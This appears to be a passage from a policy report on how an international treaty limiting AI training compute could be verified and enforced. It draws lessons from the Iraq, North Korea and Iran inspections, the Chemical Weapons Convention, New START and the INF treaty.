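Good inspectors would be expensive. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate could borrow engineers from governments, but the inspected state would have more reason to suspect that they were still working for those governments.

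### Iraq and the charge of spying

UN inspectors in Iraq faced such doubts in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for most of its staff and much of its intelligence. Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying for the United States.

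In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. American officials acknowledged that some of their agents had worked under cover on inspection teams. UNSCOM had left Iraq the month before, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Late in 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission that employed its inspectors as UN staff.

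*Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021) calls UNSCOM's investigative work brilliant but finds that the inspectors could never guarantee that Iraq had disarmed completely. Access to good intelligence helped them only occasionally, and their connection to it gave Iraq a real grievance to use against them.

Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and foreign powers would use this to attack him. Many governments took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. A state that refuses to open a data centre may likewise be protecting military secrets.

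### Letting inspectors check without letting them copy

Existing treaties protect secrets by controlling what inspectors see. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but must make every reasonable effort to show compliance another way. The accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and the final report records any refusal. The test-ban treaty gives the inspected state 48 hours to comment on the draft report and identify information that should stay within the technical staff. The treaty also forbids states from using these protections to conceal a violation.

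One of these protections, the chemical convention's rule that the inspected state may log off its computers before inspectors enter, would defeat an AI inspection. The rule does little harm when inspectors are looking for nerve agents, but they could learn almost nothing from a switched-off data centre about what its chips were calculating.

The AI texts require inspectors to take "absolute care" with secrets and to pass only relevant information to the Executive Council. The November agreement undermines this protection because its technical body gives the United States and China unfiltered information, including inspection results. An American company's secrets would therefore be safe from China only if the inspectors never recorded them.

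Harack and colleagues propose using cryptography to avoid much of this conflict. While a data centre runs, trusted hardware would produce a "commitment" for each piece of code and data, a short string that reveals nothing about the file but would no longer match it if anyone changed the file. The operator would later send the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Computers there would check that the files matched their commitments, then run the inspectors' tests on them. Only the result would leave the building, for example that a training run had used less than 10^24 FLOP. The inspectors could keep their tests secret too, so the operator could not prepare for them.

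The method could also help with the earlier example of a 5 × 10^23 FLOP run, which is lawful for training a new model but not for further training of an old one. A program in the neutral centre could compare the run's starting point with models from before the agreement and measure how much the new model had inherited from them. People would still have to decide how much inheritance counts as further training of an old model.

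The commitments could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices in the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices in as little as several months, without the most advanced chip factories, but they do not know how hard or expensive it would be to install them everywhere. They judge that states could not verify limits on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. In making that estimate, they assume that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can spread training across many small sites.

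Armed forces would be the hardest to satisfy, because they may not want a rival to know even where their chips are. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment. They also suggest research on sealed, monitored containers that an army could move to undisclosed places, so that inspectors would know what the chips were doing without knowing where they were. None of this would work at an undeclared site, where no trusted hardware would have recorded commitments.

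### From facts to a verdict

Inspectors can establish that a building contains 20,000 chips, but that finding alone does not prove that the state has violated the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Trapp, the OPCW's technical staff establish the facts and the Executive Council decides whether a state has complied, which the negotiators understood as a political judgement. The convention's text does not clearly assign that decision to anyone. Some negotiators wanted to leave it to each state, while others expected the Council to make it. Trapp infers the Council's power mainly from its voting rules.

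Those rules make it much easier to inspect a state than to find it non-compliant. An inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it, but a finding of non-compliance is a matter of substance and needs 28 votes in favour, so 14 members can prevent one by withholding their votes. The accused state may also take part in the review. However, the inspection report goes to every Party, so governments can read the evidence even when the Council reaches no verdict.

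North Korea became the main test of how a council judges foreign intelligence. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store waste from this work. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites, but North Korea refused.

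Blix had the photographs shown to the Board of Governors in a closed session, and the Board gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, seven weeks after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, but the special inspection never took place.

The photographs came from an adversary of North Korea, but the samples did not, and together they made a much stronger case than either alone. An AI agency would similarly need its own evidence, such as power measurements or a discrepancy in the chip register, to set beside a government's satellite images. It would also have to work faster, because although seven weeks was quick for a diplomatic body, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass even 10^25 FLOP four times in that period.

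The dispute in Syria was over who had used chemical weapons. From 2014, an OPCW fact-finding mission could report whether an attack had involved them but could not name the attacker. A joint OPCW-UN team could name attackers until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself.

Its new investigation team concluded in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team later blamed the Syrian government for other attacks, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) explains that such findings had become harder to reach because the convention's drafters had wars between states in mind, whereas in Syria both the government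 and armed groups were fighting.

The new power divided the organisation. In 2019, Trapp described a growing controversy over whether these investigations were wise or even legal. According to FDD, Russia pressed some states to abstain or vote against American positions, which was easier because OPCW ballots are open. FDD found that this delayed the organisation's work but did not halt it, since Russia could not gather enough votes. In the Security Council, Russia had been able to block such work with its veto alone.

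A data centre is easier to link to a state than a gas attack is, because it stands on a state's territory, but rented computing complicates this. If a company in one country hired an engineer in another to train a forbidden model on chips in a third, each government could blame the others. Scher and colleagues anticipate a similar case in their ban on dangerous research, which makes each state responsible for the part that happens in its own jurisdiction.

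In both AI texts, the Executive Council would judge the inspectors' results under its usual voting rule. Article X does not require anyone to share those results with all Parties, so if the Council deadlocked, most governments might never see the evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every Party receives the inspectors' report. A similar rule here would let governments judge the evidence for themselves.

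## From a finding to a response

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give its Executive Council four possible responses once it has found a violation. The council could require more monitoring or restrict the Party's AI activities, make the Party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, which can include military force. The draft does not match these responses to particular offences or set a deadline for the finding or the response. Under the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues, countries would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate if a project continued. That agreement also sets no timetable.

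### Four kinds of trigger

A late declaration is the easiest violation to establish, because each Party must update its chip register at least every 90 days and nobody can dispute a missed deadline. The cause may be a slow ministry, so a request for clarification is a reasonable first step, followed by extra inspections if the update still does not arrive.

Refused access is just as easy to establish but harder to interpret, because innocent governments also turn inspectors away to protect military secrets. Under the September draft, if the agency cannot get enough assurance about what the chips in a declared data centre are doing, the owner must power them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. The draft has no such rule for an undeclared building, where a refusal is more worrying.

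A count reveals missing chips when it finds fewer than the register lists. The draft treats broken and surplus chips as working until the agency certifies their destruction, so a state could not explain a gap by claiming it had scrapped the missing chips. But the draft sets no consequence for the gap itself. Inspectors could begin with a full inventory, and suppliers could withhold new chips until the state accounted for the missing ones.

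A forbidden training run requires the most proof, because someone has to show how much compute it used and sometimes whether the model was new. A Party that discovers such a run on its territory must halt and report it, and only the agency can allow it to resume. This rule needs no vote, and it would work against a reckless company but not against a government running the project itself.

The table sets one possible scale of responses beside what the September draft specifies.

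| Trigger | What someone has to establish | First response | If the problem continues | September draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late register | a date has passed | request for clarification | extra inspections | 90-day deadline, no set penalty |
| Refused access | inspectors could not enter | chips off at a declared site; no new chips for the state if the site is undeclared | sanctions | 24-hour deadline; chips off at declared sites only |
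| Missing chips | a count falls short of the register | full inventory, more monitoring | supply cut until the state accounts for them | records and observed transfers, no set penalty |
| Forbidden training run | amount of compute, sometimes the model's origin | chips off | surrender of chips, sanctions | host must halt and report the run; Council may choose further steps |

The draft's list of penalties does not include cutting off supply. Chip sales between Parties have a presumption of approval, which the agency could probably set aside for a violator. Chip-making equipment has no such presumption, and approval depends on the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The agency could therefore deny a violator new equipment more easily than new chips.

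### Racing the breakout time

A response can prevent a forbidden training run only if

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time lasts from the start of the training run until someone notices it. Decision time then lasts until someone with authority orders a response, and response time lasts from that order until the chips stop.

If a training run achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical speed at 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform

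10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second

and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 2.9 days. The earlier figure of 28 hours assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of theoretical speed. The slower assumptions give an institution two and a half times as long to act.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
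| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.6 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Ordinary diplomacy is fast enough to deal with a hidden cluster of 16 chips, but no council could stop a cluster of 100,000 chips from passing 10^24 FLOP, because the run would take only about seven hours. The same cluster would take 29 days to reach a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, which is long enough for an inspection and a vote. But if algorithms improved threefold a year and the Parties lowered the ceiling to match, that time would fall to about ten days after one year and just over three days after two.

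Detection alone can take up all the time available for a response. If the register were the only check, a thief who removed chips the day after an update would have 90 days before the next one. About 325 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cameras and inspectors at the site should reveal the loss much sooner, so the register is mainly useful as a record to compare with camera footage and inspection findings.

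The September draft's procedure for clarification is too slow for the larger clusters. A Party that suspects another must notify it, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish its run on the third day. However, a Party can request a challenge inspection without waiting for an explanation, and once the agency calls for the inspection, the host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

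Suppose a rival notices the run on its first day and the Council takes one day to vote. If the rival asks for clarification first, inspectors enter after seven days, four days after the run ends. If it requests an inspection at once, they enter after two days, when the run is about two thirds complete and 22 hours remain to examine the site, reach a verdict and stop the chips. A rival is unlikely to notice a run at an undeclared site this quickly.

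At a declared site, monitoring equipment could flag a possible violation within hours and a technician could cut the power within minutes, so almost all of the delay would come from deciding how to respond.

### Decisions to take in advance

Governments can decide within hours only if they make most of the decision before a violation occurs. They could authorise the agency's duty officer to order chips switched off for 72 hours if monitoring fails or a run exceeds its approved size. The Council would review the order during that time.

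A mistaken order would be fairly cheap. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, so if they last five years, three idle days waste about $500,000 of their value. The agency could compensate the owner for that and for lost business. Data centres that serve hospitals or banks would need backup capacity elsewhere.

The Parties would also have to agree on what happens by default after 72 hours. In a two-member council where each member has a veto, the default would settle most cases. If the chips came back on unless both members objected, the host government could wait three days. If they stayed off until both consented, the rival could keep a lawful data centre closed. A better rule would keep the chips off until inspectors confirmed particular facts, for example that the run had stopped and the monitoring worked again, because neither government would then need the other's vote.

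A shutdown order also has to be carried out at the site. If the host's own soldiers guard the site, they can ignore the duty officer. Chips whose licences lapse would stop without the host's cooperation, but if the site doesn't use them, other states can respond only with supply cuts and sanctions, which take months to have an effect. These penalties cannot stop a training run already under way. They can deter a government from starting one, or limit what it does next, but only if it expects them to happen.

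### How the IAEA refers a case

The nuclear record gives some idea of what governments can expect. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a state has broken its obligations, it must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this process as clear and automatic in theory, since the Statute uses "shall" at each step.

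In practice the Board decides when to make the finding, and the Statute sets no deadline. The agency's own penalties are mild. If the state does not correct the breach "within a reasonable time", the Board can suspend technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. This requires nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them.

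| State | How the case came to light | Report to the Security Council | Time between them | What followed in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | July 1991 | weeks | condemnation; Iraq was already under sanctions |
| Romania | disclosure by a new government, 1992 | June 1992 | months | no action |
| North Korea | discrepancies in samples, 1992 | April 1993 | about 9 months | an appeal to stay in the NPT; first sanctions in 2006 |
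| Libya | its own announcement, December 2003 | March 2004 | 3 months | praise for Libya's decision |
| Iran | disclosure by an exile group, August 2002 | February 2006 | 3.5 years | sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | Israel's bombing of a suspected reactor, September 2007 | June 2011 | almost 4 years | no action |
| Iran | uranium traces, under investigation since 2018 | September 2026 | about 8 years | veto of a sanctions monitoring panel eight days later |

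The three quickest referrals concerned a defeated country and two governments that had confessed. When a government denied the charge, the Board took between nine months and eight years to refer the case. Some of that time was spent collecting samples and waiting for answers, but in Iran's case the Board chose much of the delay.

### Iran from 2002 to 2010

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. By November 2003 the IAEA had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. The Board deplored this but did not call it non-compliance, because that finding would have obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council.

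Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran at the time. Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment, and from December it gave inspectors wider access than its basic agreement required. The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that enrichment plants use.

On 24 September 2005 the IAEA Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council until 4 February 2006, when it voted 27 to 3 to do so, with Russia and China in favour. Iran responded by ending the inspectors' wider access.

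The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July 2006 and imposed its first sanctions that December, 15 months after the finding and more than four years after the exiles' disclosure. It tightened the sanctions in later resolutions, the last in 2010. Meanwhile, Iran's enrichment programme grew from fewer than 200 operating centrifuges in early 2006 to about 19,000 installed centrifuges by 2015.

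Settling the facts took even longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran and the IAEA agreed in August 2007 on a plan to clarify the open questions about Iran's nuclear past. The agency delivered its final assessment of possible military work in December 2015.

### The 2015 deal and snapback

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and wider inspections, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union lifted sanctions. The deal set deadlines for disputes, which the IAEA's Statute had not done.

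If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the two sides had 14 days to reach an agreement. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the participants had seven days to advise on a solution. Five of its eight votes were enough, so Russia, China and Iran together could not block the advice. Iran then had three days to comply. The procedure could take 24 days, long enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents to complete 10^24 FLOP eight times.

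A participant could complain to the Joint Commission that another had broken the deal, and the Commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days. During the same period, a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion, which the Commission had five days to consider. If the complaint was still unresolved, the accuser could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".

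Once notification started the snapback, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. The procedure could take 65 days from complaint to sanctions.

The snapback rule reversed the effect of the veto. Russia or China can normally protect Iran by vetoing a Security Council resolution to impose sanctions. Under snapback, the Council had to pass a resolution to stop sanctions from returning, so the United States, Britain or France could bring them back by vetoing it. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, when nobody knew whether anyone would use it.

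UN sanctions on Iran would return automatically under the nuclear deal's "snapback" mechanism, but a participant in the deal had to trigger it by notifying the Security Council. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt because it was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany began the dispute procedure in January 2020 but waited more than five and a half years to notify the Council, even though Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. They feared that snapback would end what remained of the deal and of the inspections.

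### The June 2025 finding and the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. In its resolution, the Board said that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at several undeclared sites, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*. The resolution did not report Iran to the Security Council, a step that required another resolution.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel had prepared its attack long before the vote, and a Board finding does not authorise anyone to use force. But the bombing began before any diplomatic response to the finding had started.

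The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, and Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the attacks, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. In September 2026 the agency still did not know how much had survived, although it believed more than 200 kilograms remained at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

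### The disputed return of sanctions

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, less than two months before the option expired. On 19 September the Security Council voted down a resolution to continue sanctions relief, and a week later it rejected a Russian-Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. Six earlier resolutions came back into force on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets, restrict arms and missile trade, and require Iran to suspend enrichment.

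Russia and China deny that any of this took effect. They argue that the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and that the Europeans also violated it, so none of them had the right to trigger snapback. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports their second argument, that the sanctions ended when the resolution endorsing the deal expired on 18 October 2025. But this argument depends on the first, because a valid snapback would have restored the sanctions three weeks before then.

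The Western case is better supported by the deal's text. Any participant could send the notification, and the three European countries, unlike the United States in 2020, had never left the deal. France also denies that it violated the deal. Russia and China rely on the more general principle that a state cannot claim rights under an agreement it has broken. No court has ruled on the dispute.

Their objections have made the sanctions much harder to apply. A committee of all 15 Council members is supposed to oversee them, but the Council has not agreed on a chair. As of September 2026, the committee had not met since its revival a year earlier, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). In April, Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September, they vetoed an extension of the panel's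 mandate that 11 members had voted for.

Britain and the United States insist that the sanctions still bind every country. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions that supporters of the sanctions could set up a monitoring group outside the Council. Several governments did this for the North Korea sanctions after Russia ended UN monitoring of them in 2024. Such a group could publish evidence, but that would give Russia and China no more reason to act than they have now.

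Snapback therefore removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions but not from the later decisions needed to run them. An AI treaty could avoid this weakness by putting the penalties into the Parties' laws, as Trager and his co-authors propose for trade bans. Customs officers could then enforce the penalties without waiting for a UN committee to appoint a chair.

### From the finding to the second referral

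After June 2025, the IAEA Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In November 2025 it passed a resolution demanding information and access "without delay". In June 2026 it ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium but again did not refer the case, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026).

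American and Israeli attacks on Iran started a new war on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Renewed fighting soon undermined the memorandum, and the inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites.

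On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block further measures, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

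The referral has not restored access. The IAEA reported on 13 November that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, and that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. At a Board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

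Iran gives several reasons for its refusal. Its mission in Vienna argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime and that the revived sanctions have no legal basis (Mehr News' *ايران* (2026)). President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

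The United States rejects the safety argument, pointing out that IAEA inspectors have worked in Ukraine throughout the war. But Ukraine wants the inspectors, whereas Iran may fear that their reports would help an enemy choose its next targets. An AI agreement would need rules for inspecting a site after an attack, including who guarantees the inspectors' safety and whether the attacker may see their report.

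### What the veto would mean for an AI agreement

The Iranian case went through the same procedure twice. In 2006 Russia and China supported the referral and then voted for sanctions, but in 2026 they opposed the referral and vetoed the monitoring panel. By then, relations between the great powers had changed much more than the quality of the inspectors' evidence.

The veto would be a greater obstacle in an AI case, because the most likely sites of a forbidden frontier run are the United States and China, which both have vetoes. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The Council could therefore punish a violation in Brazil, which has no veto, but the United States or China could block punishment for a violation on its own territory.

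The September draft largely avoids this problem by giving the decision to its own Executive Council, where nobody has a veto. However, a majority of the Council could only call for sanctions. Each Party would still decide whether to impose them, and few might be willing to break off trade with the United States or China.

### Automatic or discretionary responses

Automatic penalties are more believable because a government planning a violation knows that its allies cannot vote them down. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, argues that the Security Council should adopt "generic" resolutions before any case arises. If the IAEA later found a state in non-compliance, the resolution would already require that state to accept wider inspections and suspend its most sensitive nuclear work. States in good standing would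 not be affected. Governments may also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whose ally will break it. Speed is an even better reason for automatic penalties when breakout times are short, since a 30-day snapback process would end one day after 100,000 chips had passed 10^26 FLOP.

Discretion lets governments hold back punishment in exchange for concessions. Between 2003 and 2005, the Board's reluctance to find Iran in non-compliance helped the Europeans keep enrichment largely suspended and secure wider access for inspectors. Iran ended both concessions as the case moved to the Security Council. Automatic sanctions in November 2003 might have ended the concessions sooner, but they might also have slowed the programme while Iran had hardly any working centrifuges.

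A rival could also exploit an automatic rule. If chips had to be switched off whenever monitoring failed, a hostile intelligence service could shut down a data centre by disabling its cameras. The agency would need spare equipment and a quick way to tell whether the owner or someone else had sabotaged the cameras, and perhaps a limit on how often the same fault could trigger a shutdown.

An automatic rule does not always remove discretion. Officials become more reluctant to trigger an automatic penalty as it gets heavier. The Statute obliged the Board to report any non-compliance it found, so the Board avoided the finding in 2003, and in 2005 and 2025 it made the finding but held back the report. The European governments waited years to trigger snapback because they could not control it once it started.

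An AI agreement could reduce this reluctance by tying mild, reversible responses to facts that take little judgement to establish, such as a missed deadline, a locked gate or a meter reading above the approved limit. A register submitted late could lead to an extra inspection, and a monitor that stops reporting could lead to a 72-hour shutdown. Surrender of chips, broad sanctions and anything involving force do more damage and are harder to undo, so a council should decide on them after seeing the evidence.

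A supply cut falls between these cases. It could begin automatically if a state refused access for, say, ten days, and end as soon as inspectors got in. The state would know how to lift it, and suppliers would not have to accuse anyone of running a secret project. But they would still have to apply the rule to powerful customers. Taiwan depends on American military support, so its government would be very unlikely to stop TSMC's deliveries to American firms even if Washington locked out inspectors.

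If the United States or China violated the agreement, the more credible response would be for the other to stop complying too. Neither would need a vote or a supplier's help to do this, and each knows that the other could. But it would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop, so it works only as a threat. Both governments would have reason to take smaller steps first, such as suspending one category of chip exports or letting their own developers resume training up to a slightly higher limit.

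## Settling disputes between signatories

A government accused of a forbidden training run can raise three different kinds of dispute. It can deny that the run took place, argue that the agreement allows it, or complain that the response went too far.

Suppose power meters at a declared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents record three days of full load. A rival concludes that the chips trained a model with 10^24 FLOP, while the operator says the chips ran a climate simulation. Engineers could settle this factual dispute by rerunning the recorded work.

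In a dispute about interpretation, both governments accept the facts but disagree about what the treaty means. Developers often improve a model by letting it generate many answers and adjusting it towards the best ones, a method called reinforcement learning. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^22 FLOP on the adjustments and 3 × 10^23 FLOP on generating the answers. The run is below the limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training if only the adjustments count, but almost four times the limit if generating the answers counts too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", the numbers inside a model that training changes. One government could argue that generating answers doesn't count because it changes no parameters, and the other could argue that it does count because the definition lists reinforcement learning as an example.

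A state might also admit a violation but object to the penalty. If it locked inspectors out for ten days and lost its chip deliveries for a year, it could argue that the penalty was out of proportion.

Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because they prevent arguments over vague wording. But governments can still disagree about the measurements. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that limit. American analysts estimated the size of explosions from seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test could look larger than it was. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they agreed on rules for measuring large tests on site.

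### Article XI and the Council's several roles

Article XI of the September 2025 draft sets one procedure for disputes about ambiguous situations, possible violations and the misuse of force. Any Party can raise a concern by notifying the other Party, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other Party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

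If that does not resolve the matter, the Party that complained can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council can have the agency's staff collect more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a settlement. If it finds a violation, it can respond with anything from more monitoring to a recommendation of force.

The November agreement by Scher et al. has the same deadlines as the September draft. It allows five days for clarification, instead of the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten, because AI develops quickly. Scher et al. hope that Parties will then wait for a ruling before attacking anything. However, the deadlines bind only the accused state and not the Council, so an impatient government could claim that it had waited long enough.

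The Council would also act as both accuser and judge. It could open a case based on its own analysts' work, order the inspection, decide whether the results proved a violation and choose the penalty. If it recommended an attack, it would later review whether that attack was necessary and proportionate. Article XI provides no court or arbitration, and no rule stops the accuser or the accused from voting. The Conference of the Parties considers the compliance cases the Council reports but has no express power to overturn its decisions.

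In a council of 15 without a veto, an accused member's vote would seldom change the outcome. An accused state without a seat faces a bigger risk, because it has no guaranteed right to a hearing.

Article XI of the November agreement is almost identical, but the agreement's council has only two members, the United States and China. Either could block a ruling against itself, and a country that both condemned would have no assembly to complain to. Scher and colleagues suggest that the council could refer its recommendations to the United Nations, as the chemical weapons council can, but both countries would also have vetoes in the Security Council.

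### The New START commission

A commission in which two rivals must agree can work well on technical questions. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission to deal with problems. The commission had to meet at least twice a year and had held 19 meetings by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

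Much of the Bilateral Consultative Commission's work was routine. In February 2012, for example, its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the number of the previous year's missile launches for which the two countries would exchange flight data. Under an agreement signed the same day and published by the U.S. Defense Department (2012), any open questions about demonstrations of the data equipment would go back to the commission.

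The commission did not settle a dispute over what counted as a launcher. The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. Russia complained that this total left out 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers that the United States called "converted". *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, puts the whole excess at 101, which would bring the total to 901. The United States maintained that it had followed the treaty's conversion rules. The AI texts avoid a similar argument about disabled chips by counting a broken chip as working until the agency or, in the November text, the Coalition Technical Body certifies its destruction.

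The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, arguing that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of America. The commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo that November. It had last met in Geneva in October 2021, but Russia no longer considered Switzerland neutral (Bloomberg, 2022). Russia called off the Cairo session four days beforehand. According to the Arms Control Association, it first described the meeting as postponed, then refused to set a new date because of American policy on Ukraine.

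The treaty required a session within 45 days of the proposed date. In January 2023 the United States found that Russia had violated this rule and its duty to allow inspections. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February, and his government claimed that the United States had broken the treaty and that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its twice-yearly data in March and its daily notifications from June, and called both steps lawful and reversible countermeasures.

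Nobody had the authority to decide which government was right. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) records that Russia still refused to convene the commission. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russian officials promised to respect its main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

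The war in Ukraine did more to stop the commission than any flaw in its rules. But an American-Chinese council would be just as vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan, and it would have to make urgent decisions about training runs as well as technical adjustments.

### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a similar body, the Special Verification Commission, which either side could convene to resolve compliance questions. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. Russia replied that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. The United States kept most of its evidence secret to protect its sources and did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017.

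The commission had not met since 2003. It held sessions in November 2016 and December 2017, and neither produced a result.

According to American intelligence, Russia first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Either test could look lawful alone, but together they let Russia develop a forbidden weapon. Russia eventually acknowledged the missile but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and the missile's container to foreign officers, who could not tell from these how far the missile could fly. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

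Russia had its own complaint, that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States denied this, and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it test-fired a Tomahawk on land from the same family of launcher, but still maintained that the Romanian site could not fire one.

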